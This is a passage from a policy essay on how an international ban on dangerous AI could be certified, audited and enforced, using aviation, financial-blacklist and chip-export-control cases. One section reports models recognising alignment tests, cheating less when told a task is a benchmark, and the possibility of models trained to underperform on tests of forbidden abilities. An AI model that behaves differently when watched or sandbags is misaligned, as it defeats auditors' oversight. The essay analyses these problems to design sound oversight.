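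National regulators impose the penalty. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. If a government fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights as their own. Like the AI proposal, this puts pressure on a government by restricting all of its companies.

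Mexico failed the FAA's aviation safety assessment in May 2021, and the FAA downgraded its rating. Mexican airlines could not expand in the United States, their most important foreign market, while their American competitors could. Mexico amended its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored the rating that September, 28 months after the downgrade.

The FAA's downgrade of Thailand in December 2015 lasted more than nine years. Thailand's national airline had ended its last route to the United States a few weeks earlier, so the restriction had little effect at first. ICAO cleared its own most serious concern about Thailand in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025. The two cases fit the arithmetic above, in which exclusion sways a government only if its companies want access to the market, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

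Shipping companies can choose their regulator. The International Maritime Organization sets standards, and the country where an owner registers a ship is responsible for enforcing them. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's tonnage, though most of the owners are elsewhere. To protect themselves, ports inspect foreign ships and detain the dangerous ones. AI developers could similarly move to the certified country with the most relaxed regulator, so the treaty body would need the right to inspect some developers itself.

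### Did financial blacklists change more than the paperwork?

Certification can fail even when everyone wants the certificate. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common failures: the holder displays the symbol without following the practices it represents, or the programme does not achieve its goals. The clearest evidence on both comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

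The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous. Grey-listing carries no automatic sanctions, but banks and investors treat listed countries as riskier. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Few treaty bodies could get their members to vote for a penalty that large.

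Listing also changed laws. The political scientist Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted ones. Morse attributes this largely to market pressure.

Behavior under those laws changed much less. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in over 180 countries. FATF standards require such firms to identify their customers. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens, which had faced the most pressure from blacklists, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

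The FATF's own assessments show a similar gap. In a 2022 review of compliance with its standards, it reported that 76 percent of countries had adequate laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Fifty-two percent had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent met the standard for effectiveness in this area.

The comparison with tax havens suggests that blacklisting changed practice there as well as paperwork, although havens may also have had other reasons to be careful. But laws are easier to change than enforcement, and easier for an assessor to check, so an AI body that certified countries on their laws would probably get good laws and uneven enforcement.

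The international body could have testers pose as customers and try to rent enough chips for an unlicensed training run, or ask a licensed laboratory to start work on a prohibited project. If 30 percent of a country's cloud companies agreed to rent out the chips, the country's certificate would be in doubt even if its law was well written.

### What auditors could see in late 2026

A certificate also depends on auditors being able to tell a permitted model from a forbidden one. For years, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. It says that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the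 model. It argues that auditors should therefore work inside the company with the same access as employees.

Two leading developers began versions of this in the autumn of 2026, after promising outside audits in a September accord with the White House. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from the nonprofit METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

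A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The last two study how models behave and what happens inside them. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

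| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, including unreleased models | Two reports; OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
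| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Saved copies of the model, training records and monitoring records | Subject to the removal of confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Its own researchers and software inside OpenAI | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", and critics think these terms fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any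 substantive conversation.

That rule would weaken one of the best ways to detect a breach, because whistleblowers rarely want to speak in front of their employer. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

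The rule on internal models matters most for a ban, because a developer that crossed the limit would probably do so with a model it had not released. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A treaty body would need to receive the complete findings too, even if the public never did.

Secrecy has already limited what one of these auditors could publish. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions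 about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines how AI agents might misbehave inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked. Companies may find it easier to let auditors publish evidence of misbehaviour than evidence of how they make progress. A ban that restricts research would need the latter, and rival governments would have to trust an auditor's summary of it.

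### Who has to prove what

These audits sometimes contradicted the developer. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion. For example, Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

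A treaty body could not leave the question open, because it would have to issue or refuse the certificate. The survey would not have been enough if the developer had to prove that its model is safe, but the developer would have passed if the auditor had to prove that the model is dangerous. The treaty therefore has to specify, before the first audit, who bears the burden of proof.

The same problem came up with a later group of models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That is a reasonable judgment for a scientist to make, but it gives a certifier no clear basis for a decision.

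Under a ban, developers should probably have to prove that a model near the limit is safe, since a mistaken certificate could do far more harm than a delayed product. Requiring the same proof for models well below the limit would stop a great deal of harmless work, so the body could presume that small models are safe and require evidence only above the reporting threshold.

### When a model suspects a test

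Auditors usually give a model a task and watch what it does. This tells them little if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

If a model detects signs that it is being tested, an audit shows how it behaves when those signs are present. A certificate would need to cover how it behaves with real users, and good audit results support that only if the model behaves the same way without those signs.

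Telling a model that it is being tested sometimes changes its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent of the time when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. If auditors certified models that cheat less than 10 percent of the time, this one would fail without that line and pass with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

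Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and similar obstacles in safety tests with how they handled comparable decisions in real use. It reports that all six did worse in the tests, and that the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. An auditor relying on these tests might refuse to certify a model that behaves acceptably with customers.

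Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference to its results, but telling it the correct or incorrect purpose of the test shifted them substantially, in opposite directions. This may explain part of the apparent conflict with peralice's result, because the line added in that experiment mentioned behaviour as well as testing. The models also differed, so neither experiment gives auditors a correction they could apply to the next model.

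A model that hides an ability is the more worrying possibility for a ban. A developer could train a model to do badly on any question that resembles a test for a forbidden skill. A limit on training compute is less vulnerable to this, since auditors can check it from chip records without testing the model.

### False passes and false failures

Suppose 20 percent of dangerous models pass an auditor's test and 10 percent of safe ones fail it. Then p, the share of dangerous models that fail, is 0.8. Let q be 0.9, because exclusion follows automatically in most cases. If a penalty also ends the project, the deterrence inequality gives the penalty needed as a multiple of the gain.

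A developer with a safe model has a different calculation. Suppose it can earn 100 in certified countries, after spending 20 on compliance whether or not it passes, or it can earn 60 by staying outside the system. If a failed model earns nothing and h is the chance of a false failure, joining pays when

100(1 − h) − 20 > 60,

so h has to be below 20 percent. The table shows what happens if the auditor uses several independent tests of the same quality.

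| Rule for a certificate | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that fail | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Safe developer's average income from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass either of two tests | 36% | 1% | 0.74 | 79 |
| Pass a single test | 20% | 10% | 0.39 | 70 |
| Pass both of two tests | 4% | 19% | 0.16 | 61 |
| Pass all of three tests | 0.8% | 27% | 0.12 | 53 |

Stricter rules deter cheating better but make membership less attractive to honest developers. If the certifier requires three tests, the safe developer does better outside the system, where the certifier can no longer monitor it.

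Real tests are unlikely to be independent, because a dangerous model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. This makes the trade-off worse. In the extreme case, the same 20 percent of dangerous models would pass all three tests. The auditor would still need a penalty of 0.39 times the gain, but if false failures remained independent, safe developers would still average only 53. The extra tests would drive safe developers away without deterring the developers of dangerous models.

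Letting developers retake tests causes a similar problem. If there is no penalty for failing and each attempt has an independent 20 percent chance of a false pass, a developer with a dangerous model has a 67 percent chance of getting a certificate within five tries. The body should therefore record every failure and, before retesting a model, require the developer to explain what has changed. A developer whose safe model fails would benefit more from an appeal to a different team that looks at other kinds of evidence than from retaking the same test.

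Nobody knows the audits' true error rates, but the international body could measure some of them by secretly giving auditors models with planted forbidden behaviour and counting how many passed. That would give a minimum estimate of false passes, because a developer with more money might hide the behaviour better.

### Auditing the work as well as the model

Auditors could rely less on testing the model if they checked how the developer works. The law professors Martin and Kelly argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026) that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit.

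A ban might require developers to get approval before starting a large training run, log every internal use of an unreleased model, and install an alarm that their own managers cannot switch off. An auditor can check the log against the chips' activity, and this check does not depend on how the model behaves during a test.

Cihon and colleagues reviewed AI certification in 2021 and found that existing programmes focused on systems, individuals and organisations, and did not certify how a process is managed. They recommended building schemes around criteria that stay useful as technology changes, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria more often. Requirements to log and approve training runs would go out of date more slowly than a list of specific dangerous abilities.

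Process rules could produce the same kind of paperwork as financial regulation. A company can hold every required meeting and still build a system it shouldn't. Auditors would have to test the process, for example by attempting an unapproved run on the company's chips to see whether anyone stopped it. They would also need to test the models, since even a fully documented process could produce an unexpectedly dangerous one.

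### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a developer for money has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

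The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment, but an AI body could adopt all the changes together. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of the principle, stating that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though Anthropic and OpenAI provide free computing for the work.

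Refusing payment from developers protects auditors' independence but leaves them short of staff. METR's assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. Developers can also still shape what an audit covers without paying for it. OpenAI, for example, approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

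A levy on chips could pay for a much larger staff. The world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would have cost about $600 billion at the price of an H100, so a levy of 0.1 percent would have raised about $600 million. The treaty body could collect the levy from manufacturers and assign the auditors, without giving developers a say in the choice. Governments can reject individual IAEA inspectors and would probably insist on a similar right over auditors, but they should not be able to choose the replacements.

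A publicly funded auditor may still lack independence if it lets the company do the checking. The FAA delegated much of the safety work on Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and many other countries did so before the United States. If the AI body issued one bad certificate, governments could stop trusting its sound ones too.

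### Who is liable for a wrong certificate

Liability could make auditors more careful. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French firm that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French authorities closed PIP in 2010, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court ruled that TÜV had been negligent. Even the risk of having to pay compensation eleven years later gives a certifier a reason to inspect more carefully, but compensation that late would do little for the victims of an AI catastrophe.

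Setting an auditor's liability for disasters caused by the models it certifies is difficult. Suppose a private auditor earns $2 million for each certificate it issues and nothing for a refusal. If it would owe $1 billion for a disaster, it loses money on average by certifying any model with more than a 0.2 percent chance of causing one, so it would refuse many useful models. If the law caps its liability at $10 million, it makes money on average by certifying any model with less than a 20 percent chance, which is far too lenient. Paying the auditor the same fee whether it certifies or refuses removes the reward for leniency, but then any liability for disasters gives it a reason to refuse every model.

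Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes putting the developers' own money at stake through a mutual insurer, which its customers own. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Its members would have the expertise to recognise another company's bad practice and a financial reason to object to it. But they might also use the reviews to hold back a competitor, or overlook a practice they all share. Their combined funds could not cover the worst outcomes that a ban aims to prevent, so insurance is better suited to ordinary accidents.

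The developer should remain liable even when its system has a valid certificate. Otherwise it would have a reason to hide problems until the system passed the audit and to ignore any that appeared afterwards. Auditors could face heavy penalties for fraud and negligence, which courts can judge from the auditors' records, but they wouldn't have to pay for every honest mistake.

### Which builders a certificate can reach

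Certification works best on companies whose governments cooperate. Such a company needs customers, chips and staff, and auditors can enter its offices under national law. If it expects to earn most of its money in certified markets, the prospect of losing them removes much of the reason to build a banned system. Certification is less effective against a model the company never sells, because the company could use a banned system for its own research and profit by selling better permitted products. Auditors therefore have to cover internal models and training runs as well as releases.

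A state outside the agreement is harder to influence, but its companies may still want to sell to members. They could press their government to join, just as airlines have reason to press theirs after a safety downgrade. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the companies trade with members. A large country with its own chips and customers could accept losing those sales, and a group of such countries could recognise one another's certificates.

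A secret project run by a member state would not sell anything, have investors or apply for a certificate. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, so it would not cover even a publicly known military laboratory. The state's civilian companies could honestly pass every audit while the laboratory worked on the banned system, and the country's certificate might make other governments less suspicious.

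If someone discovered the project, the state could lose its certificate, which would add to the penalty (S). But the audits would do little to expose the project, apart from providing an occasional clue, such as researchers or chips disappearing from a licensed company. Deterring a hidden site with 1,000 chips would take a penalty of about 12 times the gain, according to the earlier estimate. A government that expects the project to make it dominant is unlikely to see any loss of trade as that large a penalty.

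## Ruling on a breach and imposing penalties

After inspectors find a banned training run, somebody has to rule that it broke the treaty, and somebody has to penalize the builder. The q in the deterrence inequality covers both steps. Losing a certificate is one possible penalty, but a builder that sells nothing abroad can ignore it, so a ban needs other penalties too.

### Who decides that a breach occurred

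The inspectorate itself would rule most quickly, because it already has the evidence and doesn't need to call a vote. But governments can dismiss its head. In April 2002 the United States persuaded other members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to dismiss its head, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not get the job back. In the draft ban by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China jointly choose the head of the technical body, and either country can veto the body's decisions.

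A board of states is slower but harder to intimidate. The OPCW's board has 41 members, according to Wasil and colleagues. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of them vote within 12 hours to stop it, so an accused state needs 31 votes to block it. Even so, no government requested one in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation is embarrassing and invites an accusation in return.

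The draft ban makes it much easier to block a decision, because its council starts with only the United States and China and acts only when both agree. Both must agree to order a challenge inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The United States and Russia used similar two-sided commissions for their nuclear treaties. The commission under the first START treaty settled disputes, but its successor stopped meeting after October 2021, and the United States blamed Russia.

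The same council could be very effective against a third country, because nobody can outvote the United States and China if they agree that it is violating the ban.

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which a new treaty body could not do. A decision needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Each of these five can veto sanctions against itself or a country it protects, so referring a breach to the Council is useful mainly against countries that none of them would protect.

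The speed of a ruling matters as much as the voting rules. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, half the time the chemical treaty allows. But a site with 10,000 H100s could finish a training run at the draft's compute limit in less than three days. The body therefore needs the power to pause a suspected run before hearing the arguments.

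### How much proof is enough

The draft lets states take forceful action on "credible evidence" of a breach but does not define the phrase. A single standard of proof would probably be a mistake, because the harm an error does depends on the measure. Suppose that pausing a permitted training run does 1 unit of harm and letting a banned one finish does 9. Pausing then makes sense once the chance of a breach exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. If wrongful sanctions do 9 units of harm and failing to impose deserved ones does 3, the body should be at least 75 percent sure of a breach before imposing sanctions.

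Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence directly. Let f be the chance that a builder who complies gets the penalty anyway. Complying then costs fS on average, and cheating is the worse choice only if

S/G > (1 − pq)/(pq − f).

When p and q are both 0.5, the penalty must be 3 times the gain to deter a breach if the body never punishes the innocent, 3.75 times if f is 0.05, and 5 times if f is 0.1. If f is 0.25 or higher, no penalty deters, because the innocent are at least as likely to be punished as the guilty.

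Lowering the standard of proof raises both q and f, so the best standard is somewhere in the middle. If p stays at 0.5 and a very strict standard gives q = 0.3 and f = 0, the penalty has to be 5.7 times the gain. A moderate standard with q = 0.7 and f = 0.02 lowers the required penalty to 2 times the gain, but a very loose one with q = 0.8 and f = 0.2 raises it to 3 times. These figures are invented, but they show why a body that wants to look tough should not convict on weak evidence.

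### Secret intelligence as evidence

Much of the evidence against a state will come from other states' spies. This evidence can be wrong, as American claims about Iraqi weapons were in 2003, and the accused state usually cannot examine it.

The draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it also forbids the technical body to withhold any information from the United States or China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, the Chinese government could see the report. A treaty should deny a suspected state access to reports about it until the body has secured the evidence and the informant is safe.

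A small panel of judges from countries without leading AI companies could review the raw intelligence, give the accused a summary to answer, and order an inspection if the material looked sound. Intelligence alone could justify the inspection or a short pause, but not sanctions.

### When a state refuses inspectors

A guilty state will refuse an inspection if the penalty for refusing is smaller than the penalty it can expect from letting inspectors in. If inspectors would find the project 80 percent of the time and the penalty for a breach is 100, the expected penalty is 80. The state would then do better to hide the evidence by refusing whenever the penalty for refusal is below 80.

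Refusal should therefore count as a breach in its own right, with the same penalty. The nuclear rules come close to this. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, so the Board doesn't have to prove a diversion.

Honest states also have reasons to keep foreigners out of some buildings. The treaty could let them cover sensitive equipment or offer another way to resolve the suspicion before the deadline. The draft requires access within 24 hours, lets officials search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, and caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. The cap protects states from harassment, but a state could also use up its inspections by provoking suspicion about empty warehouses.

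### Penalties short of force

The mildest penalty is publicity. The inspectorate could publish a finding within days at almost no cost. Publicity could do serious harm to a company that depends on customers and recruits, but it may not hurt a government whose voters like the project. News that one country is close to a banned system could also frighten its rivals into starting their own, so the inspectorate should include in its finding whether the project has stopped.

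Members could also withdraw shared benefits from a violator. In April 2021, the OPCW's members took away Syria's vote and its right to hold office because of chemical attacks in March 2017. The members gave up little by doing this, but the penalty came four years late and probably hurt Syria very little. An AI body would have more to withhold if its members relied on it for chips.

Companies and the people who run them face much heavier penalties under national law. The draft requires every government to punish its own researchers and organisations severely enough to deter them, and its commentary suggests that deliberately trying to build superintelligence could become a crime against humanity. American export law already allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Prison has an advantage over a fine because an employer cannot take on the punishment for an employee.

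Fines are often too small to deter violations. In 2023, about a year and a half after the last sale, the US government fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. The fine was more than twice the government's estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales. A company that keeps its profit and is fined twice that amount can still expect to gain from cheating if the chance of being caught and fined is below 50 percent.

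Visa bans take only days to impose and work against officials, executives and scientists who want to travel. The country imposing them loses some talented immigrants. Banning all of a country's researchers would backfire by keeping them at home, where they could work on the prohibited project.

Trade and financial sanctions can hurt a whole economy, but the countries imposing them lose trade too. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia's economy shrank by only 1 or 2 percent that year, the war continued, and European households paid far more for energy.

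Cutting off access to technology can halt a single company's main operations within weeks. In April 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because it had broken a settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE announced the next month that it had stopped its main operations. President Trump then intervened, and by July ZTE had its suppliers back in exchange for a $1 billion fine and $400 million held in escrow against further violations. The penalty was fast and severe, but how long it lasted depended on the president.

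The table gives rough judgements of q for each measure, based on these cases and on the chip controls described below. The company is under a cooperating government.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | Cost to the punisher | Speed | q for a company | q for a great power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Inspectorate | Very low | Days | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Loss of shared benefits | Treaty members | Low | Months or years | 0.8 | 0.4 |
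| Liability under national law | Regulators and courts | Legal costs; perhaps a weaker national industry | Days for an order to stop, years for a fine | 0.9 | Near 0 |
| Visa bans | Individual governments | Some lost talent | Days | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Large economies | Lost trade and retaliation | Weeks to impose, years to work | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cut-off of chips, tools and cloud access | Governments of supplier countries, and the suppliers | Lost sales and retaliation | Hours for cloud access, years for chips and tools | 0.7 | 0.2 |

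### What American chip controls have achieved

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. Although these controls are meant to protect an American lead rather than punish a treaty breach, they are the best evidence of what cutting off a country's access to chips and chipmaking tools can do.

They have limited Chinese companies' computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. The effect on models seems smaller. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind.

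Part of the explanation is that China still had access to many chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The renting was generally legal. Several sources give evidence of the smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, enough power for 1.5 million H100s at about a kilowatt each.

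The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese customers. Grunewald reports that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips when it audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the 50,000 were missing and each was about as fast as an H100, they would be more than six times the 7,900 hidden chips that a ban could tolerate under the earlier assumptions.

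The case also shows how slowly penalties can follow suspicion. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and almost no money, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. According to Rhodium Group, the US Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer got in touch, and for months delayed blacklisting Megaspeed despite pressure from the Treasury Secretary. The department acted on November 23, 2026, after a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had become public, and 17 months after Nvidia's own listing.

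In testimony on December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time Huang had acknowledged smuggling to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. McGuire thinks the most important question was how many chips had reached China, which Huang did not answer.

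Senators blamed the government as well as the company. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked in her opening statement why the government had allowed the sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary in case he does not appear voluntarily. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that President Trump had called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. A treaty body that relied on the US government to penalise Nvidia would have had to overcome the administration's support for Huang.

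The government has since tightened the rules. A regulation issued on November 16 requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and stops Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips they are not allowed to buy. McGuire welcomes the regulation but points out that Chinese firms inside the United States can still buy the chips. A treaty could avoid some of these gaps by tracking where every chip is, instead of relying on the buyer's nationality.

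### Why a cut-off hurts some states less

Cutting off a country's chip imports leaves its existing chips running. Suppose a country has 2 million chips, imports 400,000 a year and makes 200,000 itself. After a year without imports it has 2.2 million instead of 2.6 million, so a training run that would have taken 85 days takes 100. After three years, ignoring chips that wear out, it has about a third fewer than it would have had. A country that started with no chips and had no factories would still have none.

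Domestic production can cancel the effect. If the country in the example triples its own output to 600,000 chips a year, it replaces all the lost imports. Rhodium Group forecasts that, under strict controls, the American advantage in 2030 will be 17-fold if China struggles to expand its chip production and 5-fold if it succeeds.

Withholding chipmaking tools could matter more in the long run than withholding chips, because the most advanced machines are very hard to copy and factories need the manufacturers for spare parts and repairs. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of a further class of machines from the Dutch company ASML. But such restrictions take years to affect a factory, which is far too slow to stop a training run already under way.

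Unlike a chip exporter, a cloud provider can cut off a customer within hours, and the customer keeps no hardware. This matters to the debate in Washington, where Huang and others want China to stay dependent on American computing, while supporters of tighter controls want to keep it out of Chinese hands. Dependence would help the United States enforce a treaty because it could quickly cut off access, but until it did, the customer could keep training models. Renting chips under close monitoring might be the best compromise, as long as the provider can tell what its customer is running.

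Countries also cannot threaten to impose restrictions that are already in place. If China expects US chip export controls to continue whatever it does, they add nothing to the penalty for breaking an AI ban. The United States could make them a deterrent by offering to relax them for as long as China complied, though that would mean giving up some of its lead.

### When the violator is also an enforcer

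The United States and China are the countries most able to build a banned system, and a ban would rely on both of them to punish other countries that broke it. Each has a veto in the Security Council. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and much of the world's trade is in dollars. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts.

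The United States and China have shown that they can make each other back down. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China answered with sweeping controls on rare earths, and about six weeks later both sides suspended their measures for a year. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to also keep the United States from fully committing to strict chip controls. If the United States hesitates when its own lead is at stake, q for a treaty breach that has not yet harmed anyone is probably no higher than 0.2.

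Smaller countries also have some leverage. The Netherlands and Taiwan could together seriously damage either power's AI industry through ASML and TSMC. But ASML needs American parts and Taiwan needs American protection, so neither country is likely to use that leverage against the United States.

Automatic penalties would reduce the role of politics in the decision. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back, but not to shield Iran from them.

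Powerful states can still sabotage an automatic system. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Governments must also carry out sanctions once they are due, a problem that holding money in advance avoids. Each company seeking a licence for large training runs could put a sum in escrow abroad, as ZTE did with its $400 million, and lose it if a panel confirmed a breach. But no great power would deposit enough to change its own choices much.

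The treaty could also stop an accused state from voting on its own case. In a council of two, that would leave the accused's main rival as the only judge, so the rule would need a larger council or a neutral panel. The panel could rule on the facts, and the treaty could fix the penalty. A great power might still ignore a ruling against it, but other governments would find it harder to overlook the breach.

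Joint custody of chips, introduced earlier in the discussion of breakout time, lets members punish a breach without agreeing on sanctions or giving up any trade. If a country's chips are in monitored facilities abroad and need a new licence every day, the other members can punish it by not renewing the licence. The arrangement covers only the chips that a country has handed over, and its military would want to keep some at home.

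### Blocking a training run under national law

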